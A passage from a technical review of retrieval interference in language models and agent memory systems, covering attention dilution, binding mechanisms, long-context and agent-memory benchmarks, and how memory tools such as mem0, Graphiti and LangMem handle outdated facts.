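| 3 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
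| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

This is the same formula as the chance of first place in the raffle between hotel records, with $e^d$ as the target's number of tickets. With a margin of 3, the target gets 0.69 of the weight against 9 rivals but only about a sixth against 99. Keeping 0.69 against 99 rivals would take a margin of 5.4. A margin of 8 is enough for all the cases in the table, so a model can avoid dilution if it separates the target from its rivals by a large enough margin.

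The target's weight in one attention step is not the probability that the model answers correctly. Large models have dozens of layers, each with many parallel attention steps, and later layers can correct errors from earlier ones. At $N = 100$ and $d = 3$, the target still has 20 times the weight of any single rival. A later step that selects the entry with the most weight would get the right answer, but one that uses the weighted average would get a mixture of mostly rivals.

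*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) derives the decline in PI-LLM from attention alone. If all $n$ entries for a key get about the same attention weight, the chance of retrieving the latest is $1/n$, which Xie equates with the log-linear decline. But the two curves have different shapes. With $1/n$, accuracy would be 33% at three updates, where medium-sized and large models were perfect. It would also halve each time the number of updates doubled, while in PI-LLM it falls by a roughly fixed number of points.

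Xie's proposed remedy, SleepGate, is inspired by the theory that sleep weakens outdated memories in the brain. A model keeps its internal representations of earlier tokens in a cache. SleepGate periodically flags cache entries that a later, similar entry seems to have replaced and lowers their attention scores, which amounts to increasing $d$. Xie tested it on a tiny transformer with 793,000 parameters, trained from scratch on streams with a single key. With SleepGate, the model found the latest value 97.0% of the time after 10 updates, but only 16.5% after 30.

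We can learn little from the comparison with an ordinary cache, because the same transformer without SleepGate had barely learned the task. It scored 8.0% even when there was only one value and nothing competing with it. SleepGate might also suppress facts that are still valid. For example, it could treat the Day 2 price as a replacement for the Day 1 price, a mistake mem0 can also make when it writes to memory.

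### How a model connects the two halves of a fact

After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can say who loves pie only if it has somehow connected Ann with pie. Researchers call this connection binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identify three ways in which models use it to retrieve an answer:

- **Positional.** The model works out that pie is in the second clause and returns the person in the second clause.
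- **Lexical.** It uses the word "pie" itself and returns whoever is bound to it.
- **Reflexive.** It uses a direct pointer to the answer, "Ann", which earlier layers obtained with the help of "pie".

A transformer of this kind needs the reflexive mechanism because it can only attend to earlier words. When it processes "Ann", it has not yet processed "pie", so what it stores at "Ann" can't include information about pie. To answer "Who loves pie?", it has to start from "pie", identify the earlier word that goes with it, and then attend to that word.

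Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so watching a model's answers cannot tell them apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used an intervention. They ran a model on two texts, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and observed how the answer changed. Here is one such pair:

| | Text that receives the state | Text that supplies the state |
|---|---|---|
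| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without intervention, the model answers "tea" to the question about Tim. The researchers then replaced its state at the last token of the prompt, just before the layers that retrieve the answer, with the state from the other run. If that state encodes the position "clause 2", the answer changes to "jam". If it encodes the name Ann, the answer becomes "ale", because that is what Ann loves in the receiving text. If it encodes a pointer to the word "pie", the answer becomes "pie".

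An answer of "pie" could also mean that the copied state already contained the finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the supplying text so that Ann loved cod, which the receiving text did not mention. The model did not answer "cod", which suggests that the state held a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself. When they copied the state from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, it did answer "cod".

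In lists of 20 clauses, position almost fully determined the answer for the first and last clauses, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. The positional signal for middle clauses was blurred and pointed to several neighbouring clauses. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed sharp and usually compensated for the blurred positional signal.

The blur is large enough that predicting the model's answers from an exact position alone works worse than treating all 20 clauses as equally likely. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well predictions matched the model's actual probabilities, the two methods scored 0.44 and 0.50. A prediction that combined a blurred position with the other two mechanisms scored 0.95.

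The blur grows with the number of clauses. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best. The ends of a list may serve as landmarks that the middle clauses lack, but the experiments don't show what causes the blur. Adding about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the clauses weakened the lexical signal and almost eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the very first clause.

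This explanation of failures in agents is an inference, not a finding. Every name and food in these texts was different, so the lexical signal always had exactly one match. In a trajectory where "Harbour Hotel" appears in three price records, the hotel's name matches all three. If the model does not make enough use of "Day 2", it has to choose among the three records by position, which is least reliable in the middle of a long trajectory. It would then tend to return a price from a record near the correct one.

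That prediction fits the errors in PI-LLM at low loads, where the wrong answers were values from just before the right one. It does not explain why models recall first values so much better than last ones, since the position signal was sharp at both ends of the list. The nine models in the binding experiments had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. Repeating the intervention with one hotel in several clauses would test the prediction directly.

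### How newer models do

The newest models in the comparison of first and last values were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. For later models, the best evidence comes from a test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). In its basic design, described in *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long, artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. It then has to return one particular response, such as the third of several poems on the same subject. The version with eight "needles" has eight of these near-identical responses.

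Scores at lengths of up to a million tokens rose quickly during 2026. The first three scores in the table come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026), and the other two come from *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for that model.

| Model | Length in tokens | Score with eight needles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
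| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

On MRCR at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning settings, so a lower setting may score worse. The leaderboard *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026) listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.5% in early September. OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, and the evidence from this test stops at GPT-6 Astra, so it does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

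The March scores support the older finding that a long context window does not guarantee that a model can tell similar items apart. All three models could read a million tokens, yet their scores ranged from 24.5% to 76%. By September, OpenAI's score in the longest range had risen from 36.6% to 96.3%, so it would now be wrong to say that language models in general cannot pick out one of several similar passages in a long prompt.

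But MRCR has eight similar targets, while the older tests had up to 300 or 400 values for every key. Even in 2025, medium-sized and large models made few mistakes in PI-LLM with only a handful of updates. MRCR was hard because models had to find a few similar passages in an enormous text, so a near-perfect score does not show how GPT-6 Astra would handle 300 prices for one hotel, or 46 questions at once. The percentages from 2025 are probably too pessimistic for the best current models, but someone would have to run PI-LLM on those models to find out by how much.

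MRCR also identifies its target by order, such as the third poem, whereas questions to an agent often identify it by purpose, such as the price for Day 2. Tests on agent trajectories are a better guide to how well models recall facts by purpose. When a job outgrows the context window in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier windows, so retrieval errors can return.

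## How well do agents recall when entities recur under different goals?

CAME-Bench, a test set by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, comes closest to the Harbour Hotel problem because the same hotels, restaurants and evidence recur in its histories for different purposes. On histories of about 23,000 tokens, the best language model given the full history reached an F1 of 0.80. On histories of about 408,000 tokens, no system except the researchers' own scored above 0.24. The drop is too large to be chance, but only part of it is clearly due to recall from the wrong context.

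### Building a confusing history

The travel half of CAME-Bench sets all its histories in the same small invented world, which has 100 hotels, 100 restaurants and 100 attractions. The places have names from Greek mythology (one restaurant is the Menelaus Spartan Grill) and realistic prices and ratings. Because these details are invented, they cannot come from a model's training data.

A program writes a storyboard before any dialogue exists. Each step records who acts, which goal they pursue and the relevant details, such as a hotel and its price. The possible actions are naming a date, proposing an option, asking for details, comparing options and deciding. Rules keep the steps in a sensible order; for example, nobody can choose a hotel before someone has proposed it. The program deliberately reuses some places under different goals. The researchers take the correct answers from the storyboard,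 so the answers do not depend on anyone's reading of the dialogue.

A language model turns the storyboard into conversation, and further edits make the conversation harder to follow. These edits replace names with descriptions, such as "the second hotel I mentioned for Day 1" for "Apollo Hotel", and split long messages into several short ones. Requests also overlap, so the answer to one may come several steps later. In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, by contrast, a reply usually follows its question directly.

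A sample dialogue shows the effect. The user suggests two places for breakfast on Day 1, Hyperion Horizon Dining and the Olympus Summit Dining Hall, and then moves on to dinner and lunch. Later, the user asks what breakfast costs at the first restaurant. The agent gives a price of about $76.22, calling the restaurant "It", and then a price of $170.24 for the second restaurant. Neither price message names its restaurant, so a search for "Hyperion Horizon breakfast price" requires linking the price to a suggestion several turns earlier.

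The other half of CAME-Bench consists of debates between two LLM agents on policy topics from the US National Speech & Debate Association. Each debate draws on a fixed pool of real evidence, about 50 items in the short and medium histories and 200 in the long ones. The debaters propose, attack, defend and concede arguments, and cite evidence only by author and year. A model can't infer the topic from a label such as "Smith (2023)", so it has to remember what the source was used for.

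### Four types of question

The questions fall into four types. All of them can produce a wrong-context answer, but it looks different in each:

| Type | Example | Wrong-context answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental memory revision | Which hotel did the user finally choose for Day 1? | The hotel for Day 2 |
| Context-aware factual recall | What does a hotel cost on Day 1, if it has another price on Day 2? | The Day 2 price |
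| Context-aware multi-hop reasoning | What are the details of "the dinner reservation I mentioned earlier"? | Details of another day's dinner |
| Information synthesis | What is the full plan for Day 1, including hotel, meals and attractions? | A plan that includes a Day 2 restaurant |

The first type can also produce stale answers.

Context matters most directly for factual recall, where the two candidate answers may differ only in the day. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that structured memories handled simple facts adequately but failed on pairs like this. Their own system, STITCH, had a similar weakness when they made it divide histories too coarsely. Factual recall then declined more than any other type on the medium and long histories, though they checked only one history of each length.

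### Scores by length

The researchers compared 13 existing systems. Five are language models that read the full history, or as much of it as fits. Three retrieve passages by embedding similarity. The other five organise the history first: SeCom divides it into coherent segments, RAPTOR builds a tree of summaries, A-Mem keeps linked notes, and GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 build knowledge graphs. For all the retrieval and structured systems, GPT-5-mini wrote the answers. The table gives F1:

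| System | Short (23,000 tokens, 144 questions) | Medium (137,000 tokens, 168 questions) | Long (408,000 tokens, 61 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full history** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.804 | 0.566 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.712 | 0.362 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.704 | 0.152 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.315 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| **Embedding retrieval** | | | |
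| text-embedding-3-large | 0.317 | 0.168 | 0.195 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.280 | 0.157 | 0.152 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.269 | 0.195 | 0.182 |
| **Structured memory** | | | |
| SeCom | 0.501 | 0.114 | 0.236 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.390 | 0.191 | 0.186 |
| A-Mem | 0.376 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| GraphRAG | 0.371 | 0.165 | 0.156 |
| RAPTOR | 0.329 | 0.117 | 0.139 |

Retrieval is weak even on the short histories, where GPT-5-mini does well by reading everything. Part of this gap may come from the test's limit on retrieval and memory systems, which could pass at most 4,096 tokens to the reader. That is about 18% of a short history, 3% of a medium one and 1% of a long one. A question about every restaurant the user considered for lunch may need more scattered passages than fit within the limit. But STITCH scored 0.844 on the short set with the same limit, so the limit alone does not explain the low scores.

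Repeated entities and scattered answers seem to hurt retrieval more than length does. Retrieval with text-embedding-3-large answered 80% of a sample of 50 questions from LongMemEval-S, whose histories are about five times as long as the short ones in CAME-Bench. The relevant sessions in LongMemEval are mixed with unrelated chats, which are easier to tell apart than two plans involving the same hotel. The comparison between the benchmarks is rough because their questions and scoring differ.

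### Reasons for caution

Some of the lowest scores on the long set come from missing text. When a history did not fit, the researchers cut off the oldest part. DeepSeek V3.1 has a window of 128,000 tokens, so it never saw at least two-thirds of a typical long history. Its score of zero therefore says little about interference. GPT-5-mini probably lost text too. It used about 266,000 tokens per question on the long set, roughly a third less than the average history contains. (The two averages may not be directly comparable, since its token use on the medium set exceeds the average medium history.)

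GPT-4.1-mini gives a cleaner comparison because its million-token window can hold every history. Its F1 still fell from 0.712 to 0.362 and then to 0.213 as the histories grew longer, so long histories are hard even when no text is missing. We cannot tell how much of the drop comes from interference, because longer histories also contain more steps and, in the long debates, four times as much evidence.

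The long set is also small, with 61 questions about only two histories. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ over $n$ independent questions, the standard error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

For SeCom's 0.236, this gives a standard error of 0.054, or a 95% margin of up to about ±0.11. SeCom's lead over GPT-5-mini amounts to one and a half questions. Questions about the same history are not fully independent, so the true margin is probably wider. On the medium set, F1 for three of the four question types typically differed by 0.2 to 0.3 between histories. The ranking of the existing systems on the long set is therefore unreliable, but GPT-5-mini's drop from 0.804 to 0.212 is too large for any plausible margin to explain.

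The share of relevant evidence that each search returned gives a rough indication of how many errors were misses. The researchers measured this share for the methods whose results they could trace back to the original steps. RAPTOR found 69% of the evidence on the short set, but its F1 was only 0.329, so many of its errors there probably arose after the search. On the long set, no existing method in this comparison found more than 22%, which suggests misses. However, a search can skip some of the listed evidence and still return enough, because several passages can support the same answer.

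On the short set, GPT-5-mini's F1 (0.804) was higher than its precision (0.775), which suggests that it tended to find the correct items but add wrong ones. On the long set, its F1 (0.212) was lower than its precision (0.268), which suggests that it tended to leave correct items out. The extra items on the short set could have come from another day or from options the user rejected for the right day. Sorting the wrong answers by source would show where they came from.

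Finally, the same researchers built the benchmark and the winning system, and both structure conversations in a similar way. The benchmark's storyboard gives each step a goal and an action, and STITCH labels each step with a goal and a type of action. Real conversations may not divide so neatly. GPT-4.1-mini also both wrote the travel dialogue and graded the answers. However, human annotators who read four of the short histories agreed with 98.25% of the reference answers, so the questions are fair at that length.

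### Logs from agents at work

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests recall on logs from agents doing actual tasks. The agents browsed websites, fixed software, queried databases, played games, did chores in a simulated home and used tools to answer questions. Annotators wrote 12 questions for each of 208 logs, or 2,496 in total. The logs average about 57,500 tokens, and the longest has almost a million.

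GPT 5.2, which read the logs directly, answered 72.26% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy varied with the ability that a question tested:

| Ability | GPT 5.2 | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling when and in what order things happened | 77.4% | Wrong-context recall, if the answer comes from another step |
| Working out what an action depended on | 80.5% | Faulty reasoning |
| Tracking how a state changed | 65.6% | Stale answer, or a change that the log only implies |
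| Condensing a log to its key information | 60.4% | Omission or poor summary |

The last column is an interpretation, since Zhao and colleagues did not classify the wrong answers this way. If it is right, GPT 5.2 lost the most accuracy on abilities other than the one most prone to wrong-context recall.

Existing memory systems did worse than a model that simply read the log. With Qwen3-32B as the language model, reading the log gave 51.8%, even though the researchers cut the middle out of anything longer than the model's 32,768-token window. Among the existing memory systems, MemoRAG scored highest at 46.1%, while HippoRAG 2 scored 44.8% and mem0 scored 21.0%. The researchers' own system scored 57.2%.

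A further experiment in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, shows where the memory systems lost accuracy. The model answered 46% of the questions correctly when given exactly the steps that contained the evidence, 37% when given HippoRAG 2's stored version of those steps, and 21% when HippoRAG 2 had to search for them. HippoRAG 2 therefore lost 9 percentage points in writing to memory and another 16 in searching it, while MemoryBank lost 19 in writing and only one in searching. Even with the right evidence and no distractors, the model failed on 54% of the questions, so more than half were too hard for reasons unrelated to recall.

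Scores on these logs depend heavily on the setup. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), the same Qwen3-32B scored 65.0% by reading the logs, 13 points more than in the original experiment. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) reports 53.6% for mem0 instead of 21.0%. Reading the logs still outperformed using a memory system in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, where A-Mem scored only 41.2%, even excluding the logs on which it failed to build a memory.

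### Long logs and dense logs

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the length of a log from how its information is spread out. It simulates a guessing game in which an agent tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the agent asks a tool for candidates with certain attributes, makes a guess and learns which attributes were right. The game follows fixed rules, so every question about the log has an exact answer, and the logs can grow to 4 million tokens.

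The tool returns results in one of two formats. The concise format lists only the candidates that meet all the conditions, so a log may need hundreds of rounds to reach a given length. The verbose format gives a separate full list for every condition, so a log reaches the same length in fewer, longer rounds. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on logs of 128,000 tokens. The third column shows how much text a model must go through to collect the evidence for one question.

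| Format | Question about | Text to go through (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

All four rows have the same total length, so length alone cannot explain why accuracy ranges from 25% to 68%. Accuracy falls steadily as the amount of relevant text rises. But this is only a correlation across four groups of questions, and the groups also require different operations.

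Some of these questions can produce wrong-context recall, as when a model is asked how many attributes the guess in round 12 got right and gives the number for round 13. Other questions ask for a weighted sum, the two names that follow a given name in a list, or the one candidate that fits every clue. Errors on those are more likely to come from arithmetic, careless reading or poor tracking of what the clues have ruled out. In roughly 30–40% of the shorter logs, GPT-4.1 found the one candidate that fit every clue. When Fang and colleagues replaced all the Pokémon names and attributes with codes such as "Item_84", nearly all models' scores dropped to almost zero, apparently because the models had relied on what they already knew about Pokémon.

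Here too, the Qwen model usually scored lower with A-Mem, mem0 or MemoryOS than without a memory system, though MemoryOS gave it a small lead on the shortest logs. Each system retrieved five chunks, but the final guess may depend on clues from the whole game. The problem is therefore missed clues, which can make the answer wrong even if everything the system retrieved is valid.

### Newer tests and newer models

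*Reconstructing the Right Episode* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests recall in conversations that each mix many topics without marking where one ends and another begins. In one example, a user says early on that new projects must run on a single consumer graphics card or an ordinary processor. Much later, the user asks which model to use, and the right choice depends on that rule. The test has 3,000 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.5% on 16,000-token conversations, but only 29.8% on 128,000-token ones.

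Standard retrieval with the same model scored 27.1% at the longer length, and its results contained the needed evidence for only 7.6% of the questions. A better-tuned search raised these figures to 56.2% and 63.5%, so the standard version failed mainly because it didn't find the evidence. The wrong options are also mostly sensible if the user had never stated the rule, so a model that picks one has usually overlooked the rule rather than borrowed a fact from another goal. As with CAME-Bench, the researchers who built the benchmark also developed the highest-scoring method. *MINTEval* (2026), another new benchmark, tests interference between successive revisions more than between goals.

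For a model from late 2026, the most relevant results come from Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*. They tested several memory systems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on ordinary LoCoMo conversations and on a test from the company GoodAI that interleaves several memory tasks:

| Memory system | LoCoMo | Interleaved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 67.5% | 1.1% |
| mem0 | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Letta | 51.7% | 50.4% |
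| HiAgent | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Hippocam (the researchers' own) | 77.6% | 88.7% |

Of the existing systems, A-Mem scored highest on LoCoMo and lowest on interleaved tasks. A good score on ordinary conversations therefore does not reliably predict how well a memory system handles several tasks at once. But scores near zero look more like a breakdown than confusion between similar facts. Zeng and colleagues had to adapt some systems to tests those systems did not support, which may have contributed to the low scores.

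Reading the whole history now works very well on ordinary conversations. In *HEAMS* (2026), it scored 93.8% on LoCoMo, compared with 74.2% to 89.4% for four memory systems, but it used about 98,000 tokens per question, while mem0 used about 1,200. The strongest current models seem to have no published scores on CAME-Bench. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect results on MRCR suggest that it would do much better than GPT-5-mini when the history fits in its window. With the 4,096-token limit, however, a memory system could still show it only 1% of a long history.

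## Why do agents use facts that have since changed?

At step 95 of the trip, the Harbour Hotel raises its Day 2 price from $165 to $180. If the agent's external memory keeps both records, they differ only in the amount and the time of writing. When a user asks what the hotel costs on Day 2, the question includes neither amount, so both records match it about equally well and the search can return the old price instead of the new one. This is proactive interference between two versions of one fact. It can happen during the search, before any model reads the records, and again when a model reads a prompt that contains both versions, as in the long streams of updates in PI-LLM.

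### Facts that changed between 2010 and 2020

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often a search returns the old version of a fact. It uses real facts from Wikidata, such as which team an athlete played for or which party a politician belonged to. Murshed kept the 892 facts that had exactly one value in every year from 2010 to 2020 and changed at least once, then used 424 of them to tune the methods and the other 468 to test them.

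The memory received the statements in the order they became true. For example, the statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe came before the statement that he rides for TotalEnergies. Each record stored its year in a separate field, so the year did not affect the similarity score. The questions named the person but not the value, as in "Which team does Sagan currently play for?"

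Cosine similarity ranked an outdated version of the fact first for 53.0% of the questions, the current version for 46.4%, and a different fact for 0.6%. The 468 facts had 995 statements between them, so picking a statement about the right fact at random would give the current version roughly 48% of the time. The search therefore almost always found the right fact but was no better than chance at finding its current version. BM25, the keyword search, did slightly worse, putting an outdated version first for 59.2%.

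An obvious fix is to use the records' dates. Murshed took the two records most similar to the question and ranked the newer one first, which put the current version at the top for 92.5% of the questions. This works only if the current version is one of those two records, which it nearly always is when the fact has only two versions. The success rate was 96.7% for the 423 facts with two versions but 53.3% for the 45 facts with three or more. A hotel price that changes every week would be in the second group. Comparing more than two records would help with such facts, but a newer record about a different fact could then be ranked first.

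### A better first result and a worse answer

An agent usually reads several results, so Murshed gave the top five records to two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6. The last two rows of the table are for a different search, which matches the name in the question against a list of known names and puts that person's newest record first.

| Memory | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, years shown | GLM, years shown |
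|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Cosine, re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Name lookup, old versions kept | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Name lookup, old versions overwritten | 98.9% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Re-ranking by date doubled the share of questions for which the current version ranked first, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. Re-ranking only changed the order of the five records, so the outdated version was still among them.

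Murshed then built small contexts by hand to test the effect of a single outdated statement. Given only the current statement, Qwen answered 99.1% of the questions correctly. Adding an outdated statement before the current one lowered accuracy to 85.0%, and adding it after lowered accuracy to 31.4%. Qwen mostly answered from the last statement in the context. Date re-ranking moves the current statement to the top of the list, farthest from the question. When Murshed reversed the order of the same five records, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. Order affected GLM-4.6 much less (63.7% and 59.2% in the two arrangements), but a single outdated statement still reduced its accuracy by more than a third.

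The readers saw contradictory statements without dates, so even an excellent model would have to guess which was newer from their order or from its own knowledge. With no records, Qwen answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM 24.4%. Once the prompt showed the year of each statement, Qwen answered 95.7% correctly with date re-ranking and 95.9% without it, so the gain came from showing the years.

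In the two name-lookup rows, both memories returned the same first record for all 468 questions, so they score the same on any measure that uses only the first result. Without dates, Qwen scored 98.3% with one memory and 32.7% with the other. The difference must come from the second to fifth records, where the lower-scoring memory returned old versions. These also left less room for statements about other facts, so contamination was not the only difference between the two contexts. But the hand-built contexts, where the outdated statement was the only addition, showed a similar loss.

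Contamination@k measures this difference by counting the questions whose top k records mix current and outdated versions. A question counts as contaminated if its top five records contain both the current price, $180, and the outdated price, $165. It does not count if they contain only $165, even though the reader then cannot answer correctly. A memory could therefore improve its score by losing the current price, so Murshed always reports contamination together with the share of questions whose top k records include the current version.

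It is less clear how well contamination@5 predicts accuracy in general. In 24 comparisons between methods someone might deploy, the first-result measure ranked the worse method higher three times and contamination@5 never did, but this difference could be due to chance. Contamination@5 also matters less when the prompt shows years, because readers then did well even with contamination near 100%.

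### Recognising two statements as one fact

Overwriting removes the contradiction, but only if the system detects that a new statement is about a fact it has already stored. This is easy when the statement uses full names. One program looked for an exact name from its list and overwrote the old record whenever it found a match. It ranked the current version first for 97.2% of the questions.

People rarely repeat full names, though. After someone has mentioned Marcelo Ebrard once, he becomes "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". Murshed repeated the test with short names wherever possible after the first mention. The table shows how often the current version came first:

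| Method | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, keep everything | 46.4% | 11.1% |
| Cosine, re-ranked by date | 92.5% | 73.7% |
| Overwrite if the texts are similar enough | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Overwrite if the exact name matches | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Overwrite if the name roughly matches | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Same, and match the name in the question too | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Same, with a table of known short names | 99.4% | 91.2% |
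| Overwrite with perfect same-fact detection | 97.9% | 82.7% |

When later statements shortened a name, plain cosine retrieval fell far below chance at finding the current fact. The question uses the full name, and often only the first, oldest statement does too, so retrieval strongly favors the outdated fact instead of choosing between old and new at about chance. Exact matching also failed because it could not connect "Ebrard" with "Marcelo Ebrard", which left 89.3% of the facts scattered over several records.

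Rough matching, which compares three-letter fragments of names, recovered most of the loss. Applying the same matching to the question added almost 12 points. According to Murshed, existing memory systems resolve names when writing, if at all, and then search by similarity. Even perfect detection when writing reached only 82.7%, because the surviving record may contain only "Ebrard" and a search for the full name can miss it.

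Many systems let a language model decide whether two statements match. Murshed tried this by showing GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four most similar stored ones. The current version came first for 84.6% of the questions with full names and 45.9% of those with short names, both worse than with the crude similarity threshold. The model usually erred by leaving two versions of the same fact unmerged, and rarely merged two different facts. But it had no list of names to consult, and Murshed tried only one prompt.

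Name matching would work less well in an agent's memory. The 468 test facts concern 467 different subjects, so recognising the subject almost always identified the fact. An agent may hold 20 facts about the Harbour Hotel, and a program that matched only the name could let a new price overwrite the address. The program has to match the attribute and the day too. The test's list of names also contained only the subjects of the questions. When Murshed extended it to 2,995 names, rough matching of both statements and questions fell 19.7 points behind perfect detection. Rough matching also failed on nicknames such as "VR46" for the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, although a table of known nicknames handled them well. The test did not include pronouns or phrases such as "the second hotel I mentioned".

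### What four memory systems did

Murshed also ran three deployed systems and one published method on 150 of the test facts:

- **mem0** compares new facts with stored ones and decides what to do with them, at least in the older release.
- **Graphiti**, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, builds a knowledge graph and marks a link as invalid when a later statement contradicts it.
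- **LangMem**, from the company LangChain, has a language model insert new memories and rewrite existing ones.
- **ERASE** retrieves the five stored facts closest to a new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. Murshed rebuilt it from its paper.

Qwen2.5-14B wrote all the answers, without dates. Unless the table says otherwise, it also made the decisions about what to store.

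| System | Current version first | Contamination@5 | Reader, full names | Reader, short names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mem0, release 0.1.118 | 57.3% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| mem0, release 2.0.11 | 48.0% | 94.7% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 94.7% | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid links first | 83.3% | 12.0% | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | 77.3% | 17.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
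| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 14.7% | 75.3% | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE | 86.0% | 10.0% | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| Cosine similarity, keep everything | 46.0% | 97.3% | 57.3% | 42.7% |

In its normal writing process, mem0 release 2.0.11 does not choose between adding, updating and deleting memories, although researchers often describe that choice as mem0's defining feature. It turned 329 statements into 857 memories and updated none of them. The older release made 149 updates and 31 deletions, but when Qwen was the model choosing these operations, an update sometimes changed a record's label and left the old text in place. As a result, the older release ranked the current version of the fact first for 91.3% of questions when scored by the labels, but for only 57.3% when scored by the text. With GLM-4.6 and a modified prompt, the updates did rewrite the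 text, and both scoring methods gave 79.3%.

Graphiti had the opposite problem. It marked 157 links as invalid, close to the 179 replacements in the data, but its default search returned valid and invalid links side by side. For 96 of the 150 questions, an invalid link ranked above a valid one. Sorting the valid links first, without changing the stored graph, raised the reader's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

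With Qwen, LangMem usually replaced old values correctly. GLM-4.6 instead wrote career histories that listed each team with its years, so the current value appeared among the outdated ones. About a quarter of the top-ranked memories mentioned years after 2020, which the data did not cover, because the model had added facts from its training. Some of these additions were true, so a few answers marked wrong may have been factually correct.

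ERASE with GLM-4.6 performed best. With Qwen, ERASE deleted facts unrelated to the new statement, and for 13.3% of the questions, retrieval returned no version of the fact. ERASE did worse on short names with both models, because the five facts shown to the model often didn't include the old version.

These results apply to particular releases and settings. With 150 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ±8 points, and Qwen2.5-14B is a small model from 2024. The ranking of the two mem0 releases also reverses when the names are short. But a stronger reader would not fix a search that returns invalid links without marking them as invalid. Showing the year in which each fact became true might fix this where the system stores it, although neither mem0 release returned that year.

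### Delete the old version or mark it invalid?

Murshed compared deleting replaced records with marking them as replaced, keeping the rest of the system unchanged. When the system recognised names well, both methods ranked the current version first for 97.2% of the questions, but marking stored about twice as many records (995 against 467). When the system relied on a similarity threshold, marking did slightly worse, at 82.1% against 85.9%, because a false match pushes a valid record below its supposed replacement. However, unlike a deletion, a wrong mark can be undone later.

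A system also has to know which version of a fact is newer. Overwriting usually relies on the order of arrival, which fails if an email with last month's price reaches the agent after one with this month's. Murshed simulated this by making the final version of a quarter of the facts arrive before the one it replaced. Overwriting by exact name then put the current version first for only 72.9% of the questions, down from 97.2%. Contamination stayed at zero, so that measure didn't reveal the problem. Checking the dates before overwriting brought the figure back to 97.2%. But when Murshed scrambled the dates instead of the arrival order, the method that checked dates fell to 48.8%, while the one that relied on arrival order was unaffected.

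Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, call this failure "ghost memory" and argue that a system should keep every version of a fact and tell the model reading them which is which. A-TMA is an add-on for existing memory systems that labels records as current, historical or part of a transition, and links each old value to its successor. It infers from the wording of the question which state the user wants, and passes the labels to the model along with the records.

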